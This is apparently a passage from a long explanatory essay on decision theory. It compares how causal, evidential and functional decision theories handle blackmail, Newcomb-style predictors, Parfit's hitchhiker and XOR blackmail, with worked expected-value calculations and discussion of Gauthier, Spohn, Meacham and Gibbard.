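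Gauthier argued that a victim who resolved not to give way cannot justify holding out by appealing to the odds, even though they were in his favour when he made up his mind. He adopted the resolve because he expected to do better with it, and now that he has been threatened, he knows that he did worse. The farmer learns nothing like this when his neighbour turns up to help, because the assurance was meant to bring that help. Whether a victim should give way once a threat has arrived is still disputed, and followers of functional decision theory (FDT) say that he should not.

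The test can prevent a beneficial exchange, as Gauthier showed with a variant of the farming story in which luck plays a part. Exchanging help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise his help whatever happens. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had made none, and by the test he should break it. He can therefore sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. The exchange is worth 10 to his neighbour if he completes it and nothing if he doesn't, so this conditional promise is worth 8 to her on average. Working alone is worth 9 to her, so she works alone.

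Gauthier eased the problem by letting people adopt policies and judge them as a whole. A man who refuses all blackmailers can weigh the cost of one refusal against everything the policy has saved him or can be expected to save him. For the savings to exceed the cost in the blackmail game, there must be more than a thousand blackmailers, including the one he now has to refuse, who would each otherwise have collected $1,000. Protecting a reputation requires a similar number to be worthwhile, but a man doing so counts only future blackmailers, whereas Gauthier's man may also count those his policy has already deterred. For a victim who expects one blackmailer in his life, the resolve to refuse remains what Gauthier called an "apocalyptic threat", too costly for any rational policy to include.

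Critics have also attacked the reasoning about assurances. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that the rationality of intending to drink the toxin carries over to drinking it. Gauthier's best reply is that the alternative is self-defeating. Someone who would gladly pay to be strapped down and dosed to win the million should prefer simply deciding to drink, which would win her the same money for less. This shows convincingly that one is better off being a person who drinks. But Lewis could accept that and still say that drinking is a mistake.

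### Constrained maximizers

Kavka's scanner detects the intention itself, and Gauthier's farmer has a neighbour who judges sincerity well. People's intentions are usually harder to detect. Gauthier had addressed this problem in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he asks what kind of person it is best to be in a prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximizer always takes the act that is best for him given what he expects others to do, so he defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people he recognises as constrained maximizers, as long as he expects to do better than if everyone defected. He defects against everyone else.

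Some economists have objected that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma contradicts the logic of game theory, because a player's payoffs are supposed to represent what he would choose. Sugden rejects this objection in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. He takes payoffs to represent what a player would choose if that player alone were deciding between the outcomes. This leaves open how the player should choose when the outcome also depends on someone else.

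If people could recognize each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate among themselves and nobody could exploit them. Without any such ability, they couldn't pick out partners and would do worse than straightforward maximizers. Gauthier supposed that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Whether constrained maximizers do better among such people depends on how accurate these judgments are.

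Suppose that each player starts with $1, and that cooperating costs a player $1 and gives his partner $2. Then each player ends up with $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, he ends up with $3 and the other with nothing. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, h the chance that a constrained maximizer recognises another, and f the chance that he mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one.

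A constrained maximizer receives $2 whenever he meets another who recognises him, which happens with probability rh. He pays $1 whenever he takes his partner for one of his own kind, which happens with probability rh + (1 − r)f. A straightforward maximizer never pays, and receives $2 whenever he fools a constrained one. Their average payoffs are therefore:

Constrained: 1 + 2rh − [rh + (1 − r)f] = 1 + rh − (1 − r)f

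Straightforward: 1 + 2rf

Being constrained pays better when h/f is greater than 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, they must recognise one another more than three times as often as they are fooled. When they judge both kinds of people equally accurately, the condition becomes:

| Share of constrained maximizers | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 99% |

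The disposition is hardest to sustain where it is rare, because a rare cooperator mostly meets people who would like to fool him. Whether it can be sustained also depends on the stakes. In the twin version of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperating costs $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000. If half the population were constrained, an accuracy of just over 50.05% would be enough. Lewis's evidential reasoner needed the same accuracy before cooperating with an imperfect replica, because both cases depend on how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to meet with cooperation.

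But the calculation compares two kinds of people. Once his partner has recognised him and decided to cooperate, a constrained maximizer would get $3 by defecting and only $2 by cooperating. Gauthier said that he should cooperate because doing so follows from the disposition that is rational to have. Lewis's objection applies here too, since it may be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

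### Can people see one another's intentions?

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers can tell who will cooperate. Students met in groups of three and talked for half an hour. Then, in separate rooms, each student played a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other two, for payoffs of $3, $2, $1 or nothing, and predicted what each partner would do.

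The students cooperated in about 74% of their choices. When a student predicted that a partner would cooperate, the partner did so 81% of the time. When a student predicted defection, the partner defected 57% of the time, more than twice the overall rate of 26%. These predictions were much better than chance, so the students evidently learned something about their partners from half an hour's conversation.

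It is weaker support for constrained maximization. Students predicted correctly about 76% of the time, but someone who had predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74% of the time. They also predicted cooperation too often. The figures imply that they expected it from about 89% of the partners who went on to cooperate and about 60% of those who went on to defect. The ratio of these rates, h/f, is only about 1.5, while constrained maximizers playing for these payoffs need a ratio above 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained. With judgments this accurate and 74% of the population constrained, a cooperator would have to give his partner nearly four times what cooperating cost him for the disposition to be profitable.

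It is also unclear what the students were detecting. Each student made a separate choice for each partner, so a good prediction might have reflected the partner's settled character or only how well the two had got on. The conversation may even have created some of the goodwill it seemed to reveal. The predictions would fit Gauthier's account only if the students were recognising a settled character.

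### Players whose changes of mind leak

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) formally model games in which players may notice when someone switches strategies. The test for a Nash equilibrium leaves this out because it holds the other players' strategies fixed. In their model, each player has beliefs about how the others would respond if she switched.

They give the example of two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing earns a firm a small reward r, and being sued costs it a large penalty p. If the firms' decisions were sealed off from each other, both would sue. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the news may get out. Suppose a firm believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing is worth r − εp on average, which is negative when εp is greater than r. If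 the reward is $10,000 and the penalty is $1,000,000, any chance of a leak above 1% is enough to keep the peace. (Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both gain by spying on each other.)

An intention can leak through a person's face as well as through documents. A person who decides to defect may feel guilty, and the guilt may show. Halpern and Pass mention widened pupils, which often accompany deception. Such signs would let an intention affect an opponent without a pledge or device.

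The general model permits much more than this. A player is rational if her strategy is at least as good as any alternative, given what she believes would happen if she switched to it. Halpern and Pass put almost no limit on those beliefs. Even when every player is rational and believes that the others would stay rational if she switched, and so on, the model rules out very little. It discards a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst result of some other strategy, and then repeats the test on the strategies that remain. In the example of the two firms, both suing and not suing survive. So the model shows that rational players can cooperate if they expect others to notice a change of mind, but not that they should expect this. They need some other basis for that belief, such as knowing how well the board keeps secrets or how much their own faces reveal.

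A blackmail victim whose feelings show has good reason to stay firm while the blackmailer is deciding, because if he weakened, she might notice and threaten him. Once she has started her program, no change in his face can affect what she does. A scanner, a shrewd neighbour and a half-hour conversation have the same limit, because each detects what a person is like before he acts, and his later action can't change what was detected. FDT's proponents claim that the victim needs neither a precommitment nor visible feelings, as long as the blackmailer's forecast depends on the same reasoning that will produce his choice.

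## How does functional decision theory say a choice reaches the opponent?

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer goes through the victim's reasoning before he does. To predict how he would respond to a threat, she needs a model of how he decides, which could be a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the model is good, it is in effect the victim's twin.

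A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if his line of reasoning ended in refusal wherever it takes place, including in his opponent's head when she predicts his choice. He therefore doesn't hold her forecast fixed when he imagines refusing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

### Where the idea came from

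The AI researcher Gary Drescher argued that people can sensibly act for the sake of things their actions neither cause nor change. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he described the theory in his book *Good and Real* (2006) as something like a modified form of evidential decision theory (EDT), and pointed to more rigorous work then under way.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Dai (2009) pictured the agent as a computer program. Any other program that runs the agent's program on the same input gets the same output. It also gets that output if it runs a differently written routine that always gives the same answers. Dai called all these matching outputs logical consequences of the agent's choice. In the blackmail game, the victim's routine may run twice, once in the blackmailer's forecast and again if a threat arrives.

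One of Dai's examples is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives him $10,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid after heads. Suppose he starts with $100 and she never makes a mistake. If he would pay, he ends up with either nothing or $10,100, which averages $5,050. If he wouldn't, he keeps his $100 either way. Dai's program pays even after learning that the coin has landed heads, when paying can only lose it money. An agent that chooses this way is called updateless, because it follows the policy that looked best before an observation even after making the observation. LessWrong's reference page *updateless decision theory* credits Dai with inventing the theory of that name.

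Eliezer Yudkowsky had been working on a similar theory and outlined it the same month. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) summarizes it as follows: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". It also argues for treating such outputs as things that other events depend on. In its example, someone knows exactly how two calculators work, one on Mars and one on Venus, and knows that both are about to multiply 123 by 456, but she hasn't worked out the answer. Since she already knows everything that will cause each display, an ordinary causal diagram implies that seeing one display should teach her nothing about the other. But if she learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she will expect the same on Venus. Yudkowsky concluded that the diagram needs another variable, which stands for the product and has an arrow to each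 display. An agent's decision is also the output of a computation, so it needs a variable too.

This is a good reason to include such variables in one's picture of the world, but it doesn't show that someone making a choice should think of themselves as setting one of them. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could include them and still hold them fixed while deciding.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) later gave a longer account. The blackmail case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), in which Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision procedure that artificial agents could approximate. The name "functional decision theory" was in use by May 2017, when Soares and Levinstein presented an early version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* at a workshop. That version calls FDT a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and Soares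 also list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among works with similar ideas, although Gauthier's test in that paper implies that the blackmail victim should pay.

### The two formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in nearly the same way:

CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here, a is an action the agent can take, x is what he has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. E(V | …) is the average value he expects, given whatever follows the bar. P stands for his probabilities, and G is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it.

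The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means setting a variable by hand, recalculating everything downstream of it in the diagram, and leaving everything else unchanged. Someone who moves a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand doesn't expect rain, because the weather is upstream of the needle.

In the CDT formula, the agent sets the variable Act, which is what he physically does. The arrows in his diagram represent causes. No path of arrows leads from Act to the blackmailer's forecast, so the forecast stays the same whichever act the agent considers.

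In the formula for functional decision theory (FDT), the blackmailed agent sets the variable FDT(P, G, x), the output of his decision procedure given probabilities P, diagram G and observation x. This output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. His diagram has one arrow from the variable to his act and another to the blackmailer's forecast, so setting the variable changes both.

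The formula for FDT refers to FDT itself without being circular, because an agent can use a variable for the output of his own procedure before he knows its value, much as one can write "let n be the answer" before solving a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who receives a threat discards every possibility in which no threat came, which the CDT formula expresses with "Obs = x" after the bar. The FDT formula puts x inside the function, where it picks out the variable that the agent sets. The agent's responses to a threat and to no threat are separate variables, FDT(P, G, threat) and FDT(P, G, no threat). An FDT agent who receives a threat sets the first of these. The agent hasn't discarded the possibilities in which no threat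 came, so they still count when it compares paying with refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, with an action for every possible observation. They use the simpler formula because the difference doesn't affect any of the cases in their paper.

### The blackmail case in full

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer predicts the victim perfectly. She starts her program only if she predicts that he would pay if threatened. Suppose he has received the program's blackmail letter and has 24 hours to pay.

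Followers of CDT and EDT take the letter as given and pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000.

A follower of FDT chooses the output of FDT(P, G, letter). If he chooses "pay", the blackmailer predicts that he will pay, so she starts the program, the letter comes, and he loses $1,000. He chooses "refuse" instead, because she then predicts that he will refuse and never starts the program, so he loses nothing.

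A follower of FDT reaches this conclusion by imagining, with the letter in hand, that it never came. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, no follower of FDT ever holds such a letter, so the reasoning that starts from "the letter has come" takes place only in the blackmailer's forecast. In a related case, Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent think of her own reasoning as "being predicted by the predictor, and (maybe) implemented by my body". They add that the CDT calculation also includes something impossible, a refusal that a perfect predictor failed to foresee.

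A real blackmailer makes mistakes, so she sends letters to some people who would refuse to pay. Let ε be the chance that she wrongly expects such a person to pay. Assume, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that anyone who would pay always gets a letter. Someone who would pay then loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse loses ε × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than $1,000 whenever ε is below 0.1%.

| Chance of wrongly threatening a refuser | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing | What a follower of FDT does |
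|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pays |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | Pays |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the agent refuses to pay when the chance of error is 0.09%. They then write that the agent would pay if the chance were 0.011%, which doesn't fit their reasoning, because a lower chance of error makes refusing even cheaper. They probably meant 0.11%.

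So FDT sometimes recommends paying. If the blackmailer sends letters to everyone without trying to predict them, refusing doesn't affect who gets a letter, and a follower of FDT pays. More generally, he refuses if the error rate ε is smaller than the payment divided by the harm. If the harm is $1,000,000, a demand for $10,000 is worth refusing at any error rate below 1%, but a demand for $100 only at a rate below 0.01%.

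It matters less if the blackmailer overlooks people who would have paid her. If she overlooked half of them, a policy of paying would cost $500 on average, and refusing would be better only if ε were below 0.05%.

### Nothing travels back in time

Followers of FDT claim only that the blackmailer's forecast would have been different if the victim's reasoning had come out differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus* points out that a prediction can depend on a choice in this sense even if the predictor made it before the agent was born. The victim's choice sends no signal to the blackmailer and doesn't change anything that has already happened. If the blackmailer has sent the letter by mistake and the victim refuses, the secret still comes out.

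Drescher illustrated the point with a deterministic universe, in which each state fixes everything that follows. A past state is "hand-raising" if, by the laws of physics, it leads to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he wants the state of the universe a billion years ago to have been hand-raising, he only has to raise his right hand. Doing so doesn't change the past, because that state was hand-raising all along. But it would be silly for him to leave his hand down just because the past is beyond his control.

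The example is persuasive partly because Drescher defined the label to match what his hand does. A forecast in the blackmailer's notes is a more substantial fact about the past, and many people will find it harder to see the forecast as up to the victim.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who worries that a function's output is already settled should worry about ordinary choices too. In a deterministic world a person can take only one action, yet followers of CDT imagine him taking others and compare the results. Followers of FDT do the same with the outputs of a function. The reply counters this worry, but it doesn't make the two kinds of imagining equally clear. Most people know roughly how to imagine someone acting differently, but imagining that a fixed function gives a different output means supposing something logically impossible, and nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how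 to reason from such a supposition.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Logical dependence is supposed to support promises as well as resistance to threats. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 there. She can't make him pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

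Once he is in the city, a follower of CDT sees that he would gain nothing by paying. A follower of EDT agrees, because paying would be evidence only that he was $1,000 poorer. Each can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that he will pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave either of them there.

A follower of FDT who has reached the city sets the output of his procedure for that situation, and the driver's judgment in the desert depends on that output. Suppose she judges honest and dishonest promises equally well. If the output is "pay", he has a 99% chance of being rescued and paying $1,000, and a 1% chance that she misjudges him and he dies:

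0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

If the output is "don't pay", he dies unless she misses the lie:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

So he pays, although he is already safe. Keeping the promise is the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, so she needn't be anywhere near 99% accurate.

On these figures, FDT protects its followers from blackmail only if the blackmailer hardly ever misjudges them, whereas promises work even if the driver has only slight skill at reading people. The difference comes from the stakes. A hitchhiker gains his life for $1,000 if the driver recognizes his honesty. A blackmail victim saves only $1,000 if the blackmailer recognizes that he would refuse to pay, and he loses $1,000,000 if she gets him wrong. If she wrongly threatened 1% of the people who would refuse, they would lose an average of $10,000 each,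 so a follower of FDT would pay her.

Gauthier also thinks the hitchhiker should pay, since the hitchhiker is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than if he had never made the promise. Gauthier disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the blackmail victim because he has the victim consider how he has fared now that the threat has come. A follower of FDT instead averages over everything that might have happened, including the cases in which the blackmailer left him alone.

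Yudkowsky and Soares use the hitchhiker to defend taking only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. An agent who sees both boxes full is in the same position as the hitchhiker in the city. Each already has the large benefit, received it because of a forecast that he would give up $1,000, and could now keep the $1,000. Most people think the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who would do so but would pay the driver are responding to how the stories are told.

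That may be so, but they also mention that the hitchhiker's story has moral overtones. The driver saved his life and he gave her his word. If he cares about gratitude or keeping promises, he has reason to pay her on any theory. The common feeling that he should pay is therefore weak evidence for FDT. It is even weaker evidence about blackmail, because the victim has no obligation to the blackmailer to refuse.

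### Acting as one would have committed to act

Kavka and Gauthier treated adopting an intention and acting on it as separate events, and the difficulty was how a rational person could do the first while foreseeing the second. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the blackmailer's forecast depends on what the victim would do with the letter in his hand, not on whether he adopted an intention beforehand. If he would give way at that point, an accurate forecast will show this even if he had resolved to refuse. A victim who would refuse is protected even if he had never thought about blackmail before the letter came, provided that the blackmailer had correctly worked out how he would reason. Yudkowsky and Soares write that followers of FDT can "simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly".

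Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for this starts from the premise that a follower of CDT or EDT would gladly pay for a device that binds him to refuse, provided the blackmailer has not yet made up her mind. The device is useful because it makes his refusal predictable. If he could be just as predictable without it, he would get the same benefit without paying. So, they argue, if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had.

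Devices also have practical drawbacks. The trustee in the earlier example charged $100, and the victim had to think of hiring him before the blackmailer decided. Yudkowsky's 2009 outline calls the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best".

A related argument is that a good theory of rationality should recommend itself. A follower of CDT who could change how he decides would want to do so for problems where a predictor has not yet made her forecast, but not for those where she has. *Timeless Decision Theory* similarly claims that followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker on a large class of problems if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to call a theory correct if it advises people to stop using it. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence and hold that being inconsistent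 over time can be rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to a principle from economics, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A follower of EDT facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, and a blackmail victim who follows CDT would pay to make his letterbox unreachable if the blackmailer would know about it. A follower of FDT has no use for either, because he acts as he would have committed himself to act before he saw anything. But Schelling's example of a kidnapper who can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't reach suggests that the principle was never meant for situations like these. Ignorance can be an advantage when opponents respond to what a person knows, and a theory that recognizes this isn't obviously flawed.

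The argument from precommitment has a gap in the same place as Gauthier's early argument. Lewis said that forming an intention is different from acting on it, and a follower of CDT can likewise say that buying a precommitment device is different from refusing without one. Buying the device causes the blackmailer to leave him alone, but refusing after the letter has come causes the secret to come out. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the blackmailer's forecast also depends on the refusal, but this would persuade only someone who already accepts that logical dependence should count in a choice.

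The anonymous post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to make the advice easier to accept by giving a different reason for it. On this view, refusing the blackmailer is "cooperating with your past self", who would have wanted you to refuse. This resembles Kavka's exception for people who take pride in keeping promises to themselves, but it doesn't require a promise. It may well make refusal seem less absurd, but it gives up the claim that the best theory of choice recommends refusing to someone who cares only about money.

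Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from precommitment gets its force from a simpler argument, that people who follow FDT end up with more of what they want. They reject the common reply from defenders of two-boxing that predictors merely reward irrationality. An eccentric who paid people for choosing an option purely because it came first in the alphabet would be rewarding a particular way of deciding. The blackmailer doesn't care how her victim decides, so a man who refused out of pride or spite would be just as safe. She responds only to what she expects him to do, and they say that what he does is up to him.

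Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks doing better on average is not the right test of a single choice, and objects to refusing once the threat has been made.

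## Is the logical link different from causation and from evidence?

A blackmail victim's refusal is good evidence of what the blackmailer predicted. The refusal also has causes, such as his upbringing and his temper, and she may have based her prediction on some of them. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT) may therefore suspect that logical dependence is just a new name for evidence or causation. Testing this requires cases in which the logical link is present and one of the others is absent, or the reverse.

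### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein devised XOR Blackmail, named after the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor who never makes a mistake finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do if he sent her a certain letter. In the letter, he explains that he sent it because exactly one of two things is true: her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she will not pay.

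| Her response to the letter | House has termites | House is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Would pay** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| **Would refuse** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there, and paying him won't get rid of them.

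Suppose the letter has arrived. A follower of EDT reasons that if she pays, her house must be free of termites, and if she refuses, it must have them. Losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000, so she pays. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying can't change whether her house has termites.

A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) also refuses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that the output of her procedure affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. If one house in ten has termites, a policy of paying costs 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average, and a policy of refusing costs 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. The extra $900 would only make the letter come when the house has no termites instead of when it does.

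A defender of EDT could point out that everyone who gets the letter and pays loses only $1,000, while everyone who gets it and refuses loses $1,000,000. But the predictor produces this pattern by choosing whom to write to. If a whole town switched from refusing to paying, the same number of houses would have termites, and the owners of the houses without them would each be $1,000 poorer.

CDT and FDT agree here for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a woman who has termites and has refused to pay, and ask what would have happened if she had paid. A follower of CDT answers that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost $1,001,000. But then the letter would have been false, even though the predictor is honest and never wrong. A follower of FDT answers that she would never have received the letter.

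EDT can make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a betting case by Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times in ten. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win or lose. If she hears that she will win, she gets $2 instead of $1 by backing the Red Sox, and if she hears that she will lose, she loses $1 instead of $2. A follower of EDT therefore always backs the Red Sox, and over ten games she can expect to lose $7. A follower of CDT ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7. A follower of FDT would do the same, since the results of baseball games don't depend on how she decides.

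### Evidence about policies

In both cases, the follower of EDT goes wrong after learning something. Suppose she instead applies EDT to whole policies, and follows the one that would have been the best news before she learned anything. A policy of refusing such letters is no evidence of termites, so she compares an expected loss of $100,900 from paying with $100,000 from refusing, and refuses. She also backs the Yankees. In Mechanical Blackmail she refuses to pay even after the threat, because being someone who refuses would have been good news beforehand. One version of Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" works this way.

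Policy-level EDT agrees with FDT in all the standard cases in which someone accurately models the agent. They disagree when a policy is correlated with something for another reason. Suppose that stubborn people tend to buy old wooden houses, so that 11% of refusers have termites but only 10% of payers do. Refusers then lose $110,000 on average, and payers lose $100,900. A follower of policy-level EDT who knows only these figures will pay. A follower of FDT will refuse, because a policy of paying would not lower her chance of having termites. The two theories disagree for the same reason about the predictor who goes only by eye colour.

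Defenders of EDT have an answer to cases like this, usually called the tickle defence. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a version of it for problems such as the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. EDT seems to forbid smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. But if the lesion leads people to smoke only by making them want to, someone who notices that she wants to smoke (the "tickle") already has that evidence. Smoking would tell her nothing more about whether she has the lesion, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to abstain. Her knowledge of her desire "screens off" the act from the lesion.

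Yudkowsky and Soares accept that EDT can handle the smoking lesion in this way, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They add that if everyone followed EDT and so avoided smoking, there would be no correlation. They prefer XOR Blackmail because self-knowledge doesn't help there. Even if a woman knows exactly what she wants and how she decides, paying after she gets the letter would still imply that her house has no termites.

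Self-knowledge helps in the case of the old wooden houses, because a woman who already knows she is stubborn learns nothing about her house by refusing. But a follower of policy-level EDT may not be able to use this knowledge, because she judges policies as if she had not yet learned anything. If that includes what sort of person she is, the tickle defense doesn't help her.

Eells thought that self-knowledge can also screen off a predictor, and concluded that a follower of EDT should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent knew how often box B is full for people who reason exactly as she does, her own choice would give her no further evidence about the box, and she might as well take the extra $1,000.

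However, if she learned that nearly everyone who reasons as she does finds box B full, she could infer that they take one box, and whether to take one box is what she is trying to decide. She could learn how many of them have brown eyes without learning what they choose. This is a good reason to think that a link through shared reasoning differs from an ordinary correlation, which can disappear once she knows enough about herself, even if she has not yet made up her mind.

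The link might still turn out to be a special kind of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the hope of an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent would treat the output of her procedure as evidence, as a follower of EDT treats her act. They had no definition of the probabilities this would require, because all but one of the outputs she must consider are mathematically impossible.

### A decision that causes both

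A follower of CDT already treats a predictor differently from a lesion. Before the prediction is made, she would welcome a binding commitment to take one box, just as a blackmail victim would welcome one to refuse. But she would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would not change whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares use this contrast to argue that the two problems differ, but it also raises the question of whether the difference is purely causal.

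An earlier state of the agent may cause both the forecast and the act. Yudkowsky and Soares draw Newcomb's problem this way for a follower of CDT, with a "predisposition" that leads to both. When she imagines a different act, she leaves the predisposition unchanged. In the diagram for a follower of FDT, the output of her decision function replaces the predisposition. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that this output is an additional object in the world, and they take no position on what computations ultimately are.

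Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal decision theorist can imagine changing something earlier than the act. He had defended taking two boxes since 1976, but came to think it was self-pitying to complain that predictors reward irrationality. He now distinguishes a decision, which is a state of mind, from the act that carries it out. The decision comes first and may have other effects. In the toxin puzzle, if a woman has really made up her mind to drink by midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The money outweighs a day's illness, so she should decide to drink, and the next day she drinks without reconsidering.

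Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show how this differs from EDT. If smoking causes cancer, one shouldn't smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, one may as well smoke, because abstaining won't change the gene. If the desire itself causes cancer, by a route other than smoking, it is better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third story, because deciding to take one box has the side effect of making the predictor fill it.

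Since Spohn rules out backward causation, the decision has to exist before the prediction. This works for the toxin puzzle, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may never have thought about the boxes before she faces them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed all along and only discover this by deliberating. Similarly, most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. It also brings him closest to FDT, because a commitment that someone has never thought about is hard to distinguish from a fact about how her reasoning would turn out.

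*Cheating Death in Damascus* calls Spohn's theory a very non-standard version of CDT. His argument also applies to fewer cases than FDT does. A predictor who has observed the agent may be responding to her decision, but her decision has no effect on an isolated twin or on aliens at the other end of the universe who happen to reason as she does.

Meacham gets similar verdicts by thinking about precommitment. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had described cases in which standard decision theory leads people to disaster, but only if they can't bind themselves to a plan. They thought this was no fault of the theory. Meacham replies that it doesn't help people who can't bind themselves to know that they would do well if they could. Under cohesive decision theory, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. More exactly, she finds the strategy with the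 highest expected utility by her initial beliefs and desires, and performs the act it prescribes for her present situation. She doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier promise. Meacham suggests that her "initial" beliefs should be the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence, since the beliefs she happened to start life with are arbitrary.

Cohesive decision theory has causal and evidential versions. On the causal version, a blackmail victim refuses to pay if binding himself would have caused the blackmailer to leave him alone. But Meacham points out that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the boxes before the agent is born, a follower of CDT will take both boxes even if she can bind herself, because no commitment of hers could affect the prediction. A follower of EDT who can bind herself will take one. A follower of FDT also takes one, as long as the predictor worked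 out what her procedure would output. So the logical link can hold even when neither her act nor any commitment she could have made causally affects the prediction.

### If I am going to, and if I were to

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, made an argument about games that also applies to FDT. Suppose a player is sure that she will choose rationally, and that her opponent has worked out what the rational choice is and expects her to make it. She has not worked it out yet herself. Gibbard says that she can accept this sentence:

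*If I am going to do A, he expects me to do A.*

But she can't accept this one:

*If I were to do A, he would have expected me to do A.*

For all she knows, the rational choice is B. If so, he expects B and would be surprised if she did A.

Gibbard illustrates the difference with a story in which he has won two prizes, worth $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. The options are $110, $115, $120, $125 and $130. He is slow at arithmetic but always gets the right answer eventually, so before he does the sum, he can truly say that if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But it would be wishful thinking to mark $130 because he would like the extra $5. The total is $125, and if he marked $130 he would get nothing.

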